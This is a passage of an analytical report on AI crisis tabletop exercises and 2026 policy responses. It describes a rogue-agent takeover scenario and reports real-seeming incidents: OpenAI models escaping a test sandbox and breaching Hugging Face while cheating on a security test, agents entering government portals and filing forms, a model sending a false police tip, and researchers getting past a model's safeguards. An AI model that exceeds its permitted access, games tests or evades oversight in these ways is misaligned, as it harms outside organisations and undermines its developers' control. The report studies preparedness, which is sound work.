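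Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the series in *Infinite Potential*. They think the effects of AGI are too large and uncertain for the American government to handle mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want to learn beforehand what officials would wish they had prepared.

In the usual version, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, in which cabinet members agree on advice for the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players discuss options drafted by their fictional staff, then recommend a response. In the second turn, they learn how the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and make another recommendation. They then review their first decisions. Some groups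 also discuss what the government could have done earlier to prevent the crisis.

Notetakers listen for the judgements that the players' choices depended on, the capabilities the players lacked, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they wanted. The session takes two hours and nobody has to prepare for it, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' first recommendations do not determine what happens next. This makes the sessions tabletop exercises rather than wargames.

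### An attack by AI agents

The Robot Insurgency scenario is an extreme version of a control incident, an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players must decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack. A week later in the story, they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

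The main finding is that the players' response depended on attribution, or establishing who carried out the attack. If China had done it, the players considered it an act of war and said the United States should move forcefully to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agent spread further. The government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response.

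The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These are the most useful suggestions from the exercise, because a government could start on them without waiting for clearer evidence of who was responsible.

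In all four sessions the players wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors as a starting point. They would also have needed help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since an agent that controlled a system might ignore a command sent over a network. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights.

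The groups were even less sure how to fight the agents. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to destroying electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Every group said that a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, would help. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Only one of the four groups noticed that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet connections that everyone else's plans relied on. This is a good argument for running a scenario more than once.

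Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four sessions, and 11 of those were in the last session. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the other 33. In the third session, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Pauly's comparison of officials with students suggests that such a group might make different choices from a real cabinet. But all four groups, including the one made up entirely of current and former officials, worried about attribution and shutdowns, so those two findings probably do not depend much on who played.

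RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, a foundation, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both of whom have long funded work on the dangers of advanced AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. Smith and colleagues openly chose to "lean into the risk of the loss of control", so the exercise does not show how likely such an attack is. A reader who thinks one very unlikely could still accept that the government has no good way to shut down infected machines, because ordinary hackers could attack the same systems.

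### A new virus and a claim to have built AGI

RAND has repeated the Viral Uplift scenario more often. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), one of several reports in the series with that title, describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

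The players disagreed about whether AI had made existing biological threats worse or created a new kind of threat. The difference affects policy, because a government that fears a new kind of threat has more reason to restrict AI models, while one that sees a familiar threat might concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. The players also debated when an attack or an attempt to acquire biological weapons would justify retaliation, and how much scientific and commercial progress they would give up for security.

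Despite these disagreements, participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. They also wanted more intelligence work and better monitoring of who was acquiring the weapons. Surveillance would help against a natural pandemic too, so a health department can support it without taking a view on AI. However, public health specialists have asked for better surveillance for years, and participants in an exercise that starts with an outbreak were always likely to ask for it too.

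The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025), a Washington non-profit, also held an exercise on AI and the life sciences with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. It was the fifth in their joint series on biological threats for leaders from government, industry and civil society.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, which involves no attack. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies learn that China's Communist Party will spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says that it has already crossed the AGI threshold and asks the government for direct support.

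The players had to decide whether to believe both claims, which they could not check independently. Many favoured more investment, looser energy regulation and giving the company access to sensitive or classified government data. Their advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI was. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted to move fast and bypass normal government procedures. Players who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

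In this scenario, the exercise seems to have revealed the players' existing disagreements more than it resolved them. That is useful to an official who assumed everyone in the room meant the same thing by AGI. But such disagreements are much harder to act on than a vaccine shortage, and a different mix of players could easily have produced different advice.

### Three European cabinets

The three European sessions are the best check on the American ones, because the players came from other governments and faced a more ordinary problem. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers the sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each one, fifteen to twenty senior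 officials played cabinet members.

The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. The cabinet could put pressure on the developer, but that meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company or failed to supervise it. In the second turn, the cabinet lost even that option because a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards as open weights, which anyone could download and run on their own computers.

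Shamir and colleagues say that six issues dominated all three sessions, although their list contains seven:

- when AI-enabled attacks stop being a routine problem and become a national crisis
- how to deal with a company that the state has promoted as a national champion
- how to manage a model's risks when the government can't reliably test it
- how to prevent misuse of an open-weight model
- how to protect critical infrastructure
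- how to use the crisis to win money and support for lasting reforms
- whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries

Without an agreed trigger, the officials used up time they needed for the response debating what they were facing. They wanted governments to set the thresholds in advance. They also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their own infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first.

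The third issue left the officials dependent on FlowGPT's developer, which decided what to tell them and had a reason to play down the risks. They wanted their own experts to test models, and noted that a government which funds a developer or buys its products can demand information in return. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the organisers, does this kind of testing, so it had an interest in concluding that governments need more of it. That is a reason to look for the same finding in other exercises. In Two Moonshots, the players also had no way to check a company's claims.

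The officials found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a general public warning or silence. They also thought that international negotiations would be too slow if they began during the crisis, a problem the players in Robot Insurgency had raised.

### Companies at the table

The American government has also held exercises with companies. On 13 June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend American networks, sponsored the first joint exercise on responding to an AI security incident. At Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours responding to an attack involving an AI system. The companies that sent officials included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first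 AI attack simulation* (2024).

CISA did not disclose the details of the incident, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the test was. Clayton Romans, who helped run CISA's partnership with industry, told Axios that the exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact at each company in an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. A missing telephone number can delay the response to an attack by hours, and fixing the problem takes very little money. The agency also planned to use the lessons in a guide to AI security incidents.

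In April 2026 the US Army held its second AI exercise, with executives from 14 technology and cybersecurity companies and officials from US Cyber Command. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, designed the scenario and ran the session. According to Breaking Defense, the scenario was a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific that had grown into a cyber war. The enemy uses AI to attack the Army's networks repeatedly and adapts to each defence, arguably faster than people can react.

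The Army wanted advice on where to invest in automated defences and how far to let them act without human approval. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since commanders might accept more risk in wartime. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, participants also discussed how to lure and deceive an enemy's AI agents, and which tasks the Army could eventually fully automate. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, concluded that using AI only to assist people would leave the Army further behind.

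Eubank may be right, because a defender who waits for approval could lose to a faster attacker. But the scenario assumed that attacks would come too fast for people to keep up, and several of the companies advising the Army sell automated defences. The Army did have good reason to invite the companies, since they know more than it does about what the newest models can do.

### Members of Congress against an AI agent

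On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the think tank behind the best-known war game about Taiwan, held an exercise for members of two House committees. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), its former chairman Michael McCaul led the participating members. The committee wanted to examine what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities.

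CSIS's *Red Kraken* sets its crisis in the summer of 2027. The Chinese military has effectively quarantined Taiwan under cover of an exercise, and American intelligence has detected preparations to attack the transport networks that the United States would need to send forces. Beijing hopes to delay the deployment and turn the American public against it. Representatives from both parties played Washington. An AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing, and the organisers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that the representatives weighed how to respond to the cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

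The press could watch only the opening statements, according to CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026). The organisers had good reason to keep the rest private, because politicians can admit confusion more easily without cameras. But privacy makes it harder to separate what the members discovered from what the hosts already believed.

Americans played the Soviet side at Camp David, but here the opponent was an AI. Red Kraken can draw on more documents than any human player could read. But its moves, like those in Payne's games, show how a model behaves, so the members may have learned more about weaknesses in American transport networks than about what Beijing would do.

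### Games about the race to build advanced AI

The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies that compete to build "radically transformative" AI. Its designers began with free role-play in 2018 and wrote a structured version at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute the following year. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

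The companies usually ended up racing each other. They told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it low priority internally. Players stole model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or secret algorithms in nearly every game. American companies tended to side with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying that AI.

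In the games, governments mostly reacted late. Players struggled to cooperate even when they had an agreement, because they distrusted and deceived one another. Companies usually came together only after a government intervened. Still, rivals cooperated in almost all the games that ended well. As the facilitators ran more games, they became more worried about a war over AI. They also came to think that an agreement would have to guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments.

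These results are weaker evidence than one might expect from 43 games. They come from the recollections of the three lead facilitators, whom a specialist questioned in a structured way, rather than from a count of what happened in each game, and people remember dramatic events better than uneventful ones. The facilitators also designed the game to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that players raced. The results that the rules did not require, such as companies neglecting safety after promising it, are more informative.

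The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, used tabletop exercises to help develop AI 2027, a forecast scenario describing how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years. AI 2027 reports that about 25 exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed it. Exercises can help forecasters notice moves they would not have thought of, but they do not independently support the forecast, because an exercise that starts from the forecasters' assumptions about AI progress will tend to reproduce them.

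### The laboratories' own rehearsals

Much less is known about the crisis exercises that the laboratories have run by themselves. Press reports disclosed these exercises in October 2026. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. The reports focus more on political backlash against AI companies than on technical failures.

Companies have good reason to rehearse for public anger, particularly after an accident, but such exercises mainly test executives and press officers. They would not show whether engineers could find and stop one of the company's own AI agents, or who could order them to do so in the middle of the night. The laboratories may well practise this too, but outsiders can't tell until they publish some findings.

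### Which findings recur?

The finding with the broadest support is that governments depend on AI developers. It came up in three very different RAND scenarios. Players in Robot Insurgency noted that most people who understand AI models work for private companies, those in Two Moonshots couldn't check a company's claim, and the European officials had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. CISA's exercise, which RAND did not run, served partly to find out whom to call at the companies. Another RAND report, *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), draws on five more exercises to argue that developers should have a separate risk function and formal routes for raising problems. It also uses interviews and other research, so it is unclear how much the players contributed to these recommendations.

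Unclear authority is another recurring finding. Players did not know who could order a shutdown of private machines, and the Army had not settled when its defences could act without a person's approval. This finding is well supported but not specific to AI, since Crimson Contagion and other emergency exercises revealed the same problem. An AI crisis probably makes the problem worse because most of the machines, models and expertise belong to companies.

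Several groups also asked for clearer thresholds, but they meant different things. The European officials wanted to know when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national emergency. In Viral Uplift the question was when to retaliate, and in Two Moonshots it was partly whether a model counted as AGI. Officials could agree in advance on a trigger for a national emergency, but they would find it much harder to agree on what counts as AGI, because experts still dispute the definition.

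The claim that attribution would be slow is prominent, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Robot Insurgency. RAND built the delay into the scenario by leaving the players unsure who was responsible in the first turn and telling them in the second. The players did discover that their preferred responses to China and to a rogue agent were incompatible, which would be true even if attribution took only a day.

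RAND's format has probably also shaped the findings, because its notetakers look for missing capabilities and playbooks. Every scenario therefore produces a list of things to build or write. The players did not have to pay for any of them or choose between them. They also tended to ask for protection against the kind of crisis they had just faced, such as biological surveillance after a virus or reviews of cyberdefence after a cyberattack. This makes the lists a poor guide to what a government should buy first, though they are a reasonable record of what players wanted.

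The same people and companies also appear repeatedly. Smith co-wrote the reports on all three American crisis scenarios, and RAND recruited some of its players on the recommendation of its own AI experts and people it had already invited. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palo Alto Networks took part in both the CISA exercise and the Army's. Agreement between such overlapping groups is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected ones. The Army and congressional games both began with a crisis in Asia in 2027, so their shared concern with China was a premise, not a finding.

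RAND has suggested that in future runs of Robot Insurgency it may give players some of the capabilities that earlier groups asked for, such as rapid attribution, to see whether they help. If players know who attacked them and still can't agree on a response, they needed something else more than faster attribution.

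## Has anyone acted on the AI exercises so far?

The clearest case of anyone acting on an AI exercise is that of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which used its two AI exercises of 2024 to write a playbook for AI security incidents. But there is no public sign that anyone used the playbook in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic intruded on other organisations' systems. The American government did a good deal about AI that year, but most of it followed real events.

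### From two exercises to a playbook

The first exercise was the four-hour session at Microsoft's offices in June 2024. MeriTalk reported that CISA's partnership with industry created it to help government and companies plan together for attacks involving AI. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists what the organisers wanted to learn, including what information companies and agencies could usefully share during an incident and where their response plans were weak. In the second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft of the playbook.

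CISA published the final playbook in January 2025. In it, the agency lists what companies should voluntarily report about an AI incident or a newly found weakness, and explains what it will do with the information. The exercises had explored much the same questions. Cisco, which took part, agrees with CISA that the agency built the playbook on what it learned in the first exercise and refined it through the second, though as a CISA partner, Cisco has reason to speak well of the agency.

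This chain clearly meets three of the four conditions for influence. The exercises came before the final text, the agency that ran them also wrote the text, and both the agency and a participant connect the exercises to it. The chain only partly meets the fourth condition. CISA was already planning a guide when it held the first exercise, so the exercises can't be why the playbook exists, though they probably changed its contents. Comparing the draft from the second exercise with the published version would show how much, but CISA's page for the series includes only the first exercise's scenario, with no draft or after-action report.

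CISA could finish the guide by itself, which helped. Writing a voluntary guide required no new law and little money, and nobody had to abandon a public position. Carol Weiss thought research was most likely to affect narrow, low-level decisions like this one.

The agency then lost much of its ability to use what it had written. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025. Its chief AI officer left and nobody took over the post. When Anthropic first gave government agencies access to Mythos, CISA was not among them. Someone in the industry told Axios that companies now found it harder to know with whom to share information about threats. In 2024 the agency had named knowing whom to call as a benefit of the first exercise, and part of that benefit was lost within two years.

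Desert Crossing suffered similarly when Zinni's staff moved on, but ordinary turnover does not explain the cuts at CISA. A source told Axios that President Trump associates the agency with a former director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election, and that this led to the cuts. In May 2026 the agency still had experienced people, and its acting director had told employees that he planned to hire more than 300. Some experts doubted that CISA had protected infrastructure very well even before the cuts.

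We can't be sure that nobody used the playbook in 2026, because companies that followed it would have given information to CISA privately. It may also have been a poor fit for that year's problems. The exercises dealt with cyber incidents "involving an AI-enabled system", and a victim of such an incident could use a list of things to report. The list may be less useful to a laboratory whose own agent has broken into someone else's computers, since the laboratory may not know that anything has happened.

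### How long the incidents went unnoticed

In the best-known incident of 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, as Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) recounts. Nobody had told the models to break in; they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test for which OpenAI's researchers had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began to contain it before learning that the models were OpenAI's. OpenAI did not notice the breach until after the FBI had heard about it, according to Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*.

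Another OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic's cases came to light in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026) adds in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself reported the episode. In July, another model sent a false tip about a homicide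 to the Philadelphia police.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected organisation knew | Who decided on the first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | By July 2026 | Reportedly after the FBI knew | Noticed it unaided | Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | Unclear | September | Unclear |
| State Department visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Unclear | By October | Anthropic |
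| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | Anthropic |

Philadelphia is the only case with dates for every stage. Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip and then perhaps a week or two to tell the police. The police complained about the delay in detecting and reporting it, but nearly all of the delay was in detection. A rule requiring laboratories to report at once would have saved the police a few days.

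Players in the AI exercises had run into some of these problems. In Robot Insurgency they did not know who was behind the attack, and Hugging Face was in the same position when it began its defence. The European officials had to rely on what a developer chose to tell them, as the Philadelphia police later did. These resemblances don't show that anybody had listened to the exercises. If anything, they suggest that the laboratories and governments involved had not yet fixed the problems.

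The exercises gave much less warning of the detection problem. RAND's scenarios open with a crisis that everyone can see, which makes sense in a short session but skips the weeks in which an agent has done something odd and nobody has noticed. The contacts people made through CISA's first exercise help only once someone has noticed a problem.

A laboratory might notice a serious attack in less than two months. A break-in sets off alarms at the victim, as it did at Hugging Face, whereas a false tip that the police never acted on leaves little trace. But the average delay covers only the incidents that somebody eventually found, and any that are still undetected would make it longer.

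In the two Anthropic cases, the company decided when to tell the affected organisation about the problem, and no public official had a say. The government had no agreed process for laboratories to report such incidents, and in October it appointed someone to design one.

### What moved Washington

The first important step of the summer was an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, before any of these incidents was public. It created a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most capable models before their release. Officials had spent the previous weeks preparing for attacks that used models such as Mythos. A new capability therefore seems to have prompted the order, since no AI agent had yet caused a public scandal.

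Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, Spencer Fane writes. It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department acted because researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Almost 20 days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls. In return, Anthropic promised, among other things, to give the government access to new models before release and to report malicious activity.

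The players in Robot Insurgency had doubted that the government could shut down dangerous machines. This episode shows that the government can make an American company turn off a model in an hour and a half, at least when the company runs the model on computers it controls and fears criminal penalties. The same order would have done little about the open-weight model in the European sessions, because anyone could have kept a copy.

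Nothing public suggests that officials had rehearsed the order. A short exercise that included someone from Anthropic would probably have shown that banning foreign users meant banning all users, though that may have been what the officials wanted. They also had no published threshold for using the power. On 3 August, five senators demanded to know what standards are used to judge a model too dangerous, which agencies decide and how a company can challenge the decision. The European players had asked their own governments to set such thresholds in advance.

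The senators cited OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as proof that the government could not be passive. OpenAI happened to disclose the breach on the same day that House members played Red Kraken, the exercise about AI-enabled attacks that DiMolfetta covered. If one of those members now sponsors a bill on AI and cybersecurity, it will be very hard to tell whether the exercise or the breach prompted it, which is the same difficulty that Dark Winter poses.

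The executive order had given officials until 1 August to work out which models the scheme would cover. The deadline passed without a public result, but the process was classified, so they may have finished it in secret. The White House then turned to the companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment has four points and relies on independent audits and internal controls.

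The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions protections against AI systems gaining access they were not meant to have. This closely resembles what had happened at Hugging Face, so the breach probably influenced the accord. The companies also had commercial reasons to sign. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) had reported in August that technology companies were proposing ideas to keep their federal contracts.

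Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within days, Anthropic disclosed its models' unintended actions, and the task force said developers must report such incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

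This is the best-supported link between an event and a government action in the sequence. The demand came straight after the disclosure and targeted the fault the Philadelphia police had complained about. It doesn't address slow detection, which caused most of the delay.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, took on building a system for laboratories to report incidents. Members discussed no new laws or rules. The next day, three agencies including CISA published voluntary practices for handling control incidents.

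*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted CISA's absence when Trump announced the task force. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group. Experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the operators of power grids and other infrastructure. Michael was designing a way for companies to report AI incidents, and CISA, which had tested one with companies in 2024, had no visible role. He may have consulted the agency or read its playbook, but nobody has said so.

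*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the six companies accepted dates for their September promises. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. These five commitments remain voluntary, and none of them is to hold an exercise. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

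A date at least lets outsiders check whether a company has kept its word, which they could not do in September. The government can also put pressure on one signatory, Anthropic, because Lutnick reserved the right to restore the export controls if the company breaks its promises. But he did not say what would count as a breach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's threat to close Indian Point was more useful because the plant's operators and the state knew what they had to fix.

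### Do only real crises move governments?

The events of 2026 seem to favour the view that governments act on AI only when something goes wrong. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House. They argue that competition between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of private companies have made binding agreements on AI close to impossible, but that a crisis could change this by making the consequences of inaction too serious. They note that countries agreed on nuclear safety rules after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and on tougher rules for banks after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

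On this view, exercises are mostly a waste of effort. RAND has run hundreds of AI sessions without a visible change in policy, while the White House issued a demand within days of one awkward disclosure from Anthropic. Britain likewise did not legislate for collapsing banks until after the run on Northern Rock.

But Wilkinson and colleagues found that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use institutions, expertise and monitoring that already exist. The financial crisis empowered central banks and finance ministries, which had the staff and legal powers to act. Covid-19 was at least as urgent, yet it led to few lasting international arrangements, partly because the World Health Organization was already weak. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft agreements in advance and rehearse with scenario exercises. They give the example of an American proposal to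 phase down certain greenhouse gases, which was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016.

One of their cases supports rehearsal more directly than they say. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and made files unreadable at over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and other health services. Some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service had a plan for a cyberattack but had never rehearsed for a national one, so it wasn't immediately clear who should lead. The crisis forced a response, but the lack of practice made it slower and more confused.

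Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises and explained each one afterwards, so their study can't establish that preparation made the difference, a weakness it shares with most of the evidence on exercises. Nor can it show that a crisis is necessary, because it leaves out reforms that happened without one. Still, the draft law that came out of Cygnus and the briefing that Dark Winter's organisers had ready also suggest that preparation matters.

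The two views concern different questions. Real events seem to determine when a government acts, while its existing plans and powers limit what it can do. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had the legal power to stop exports but apparently no procedure designed for AI models, so it treated a faulty safeguard as an export problem. In October the government had a playbook for AI incidents, but CISA, the agency responsible for it, had lost staff and political support. The task force began to design a new reporting process instead. If the playbook did go unused, that is better evidence of CISA's condition than of the value of rehearsal.

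Some influence may be hidden. The White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures in August, and officials who had attended a RAND session may have helped write them. RAND does not name its players, so outsiders can't check whether any of them later worked on the export order or the accord. Attending a session may also have helped some players see the problem sooner when Hugging Face was attacked. That would be the kind of gradual influence the naval games had. A task force memorandum citing an exercise, or a statement from Michael about where his reporting system came from, would be much better evidence than anything now public.

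## How should an AI incident exercise be designed?

Organisers should start from a decision that somebody has to make soon, and add only enough scenario detail to force it. That decision determines most of the other design choices, such as who needs to attend and what to record. Most advice on these choices comes from people who run exercises, and little of it is based on comparing designs.

### Start from a decision

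An exercise can inform a pending decision, such as who in a laboratory may stop an AI agent that seems to be misbehaving. Suppose only the head of research can do so now, and the executives will vote in three weeks on a rule that would let the engineer on duty stop any internal run for up to 24 hours without asking. The exercise would favour the new rule if the engineer had good evidence after ten minutes and then waited an hour for permission, and would count against it if the engineer stopped the wrong run and ruined a month of work.

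An organiser who starts from a story picks a striking threat, writes the scenario and then looks for something the players could discuss. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) ran 25 exercises for 743 participants, mostly students. In *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, they report that designers who did not first find out what the players needed tended to choose topics that interested the designers themselves, and that the resulting exercises worked technically but had little effect. One obstacle to a useful wargame that Downes-Martin and colleagues list is a sponsor who cares more about the scenario than the objectives.

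An exercise can reveal things nobody thought to ask about, such as the players' caution at Camp David, and starting from a narrow question can make such discoveries less likely. But even an exploratory exercise can help with a decision, such as which plan to write first, and the organiser can leave some time for the unexpected.

A worse danger is that the sponsor has already decided. Before agreeing to run an exercise, the organiser should ask the sponsor to write down a result that would change the decision. If the sponsor can't think of one, the exercise may still be good training, but nobody should present it as a test. The question must also suit the method. In her article for War on the Rocks, Bartels advises against using a wargame when the answer is a number. An exercise can show that nobody knows who is allowed to stop an agent, but it can't predict how often the laboratory's agents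 will break out.

### Choosing scenarios

Planners can easily focus on one vivid threat and neglect the others. In the 2000s the American government used 15 national scenarios to work out what its emergency services should be able to do, and 12 of them were about terrorism. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to argue for choosing scenarios systematically. In capability-based planning, a government asks what it must be able to do across many possible crises, without first predicting which one is most likely.

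One method is to sort AI crises into four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, the designers choose three features with two possible values each and look for a scenario for each combination, which gives eight scenarios per class. For cyberattacks, the features are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether a person approves its actions.

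Few organisations can hold eight exercises on one kind of threat. Four are enough to combine each value of one feature with each value of every other, if the organiser picks them carefully. These invented cyber scenarios do so:

| Does anyone intend the harm? | Who has access to the AI? | Does a person approve its actions? | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A few | Yes | Military hackers plan an attack with a secret model and approve each step |
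| Yes | Many | No | Criminals release agents, built on an open-weight model, that choose their own victims |
| No | A few | No | A laboratory's agent breaks into another company's systems during a test |
| No | Many | Yes | Thousands of companies approve the same faulty software repair written by AI |

The third scenario resembles OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Most public AI exercises about cyberattacks have had a deliberate attacker, such as the criminals in the FlowGPT sessions and China in Red Kraken. RAND's Robot Insurgency, where nobody knows the agents' motives, comes closest to fitting the bottom half of the table. An organiser who had filled in such a table in 2025 would have noticed the gap.

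The next step is to decide which part of the response to test. For each capability a government might need, Mengesha and colleagues ask whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could provide it without preparation, and whether anything else could take its place. An exercise is most useful for capabilities that need preparation and have no substitute. In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy they tried. An exercise about who is in charge is therefore unlikely to be wasted, even if the real crisis differs from the scenario. The evidence is thin, however, because the team rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities and did the rating themselves.

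Sampling makes bias easier to see but doesn't remove it, because somebody still chooses the three features, and another team would choose differently. Mengesha and colleagues preferred the more severe scenarios when several fitted one combination. That preference makes sense for a national plan, but laboratories need to rehearse mild incidents too, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

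Laboratories can take details for an exercise from their own safety work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a safety engineering method in which analysts look for ways the controls on a system could fail and cause a loss. It proposes that AI companies share the resulting scenarios with governments, which could use them in exercises.

### Who plays and who runs it

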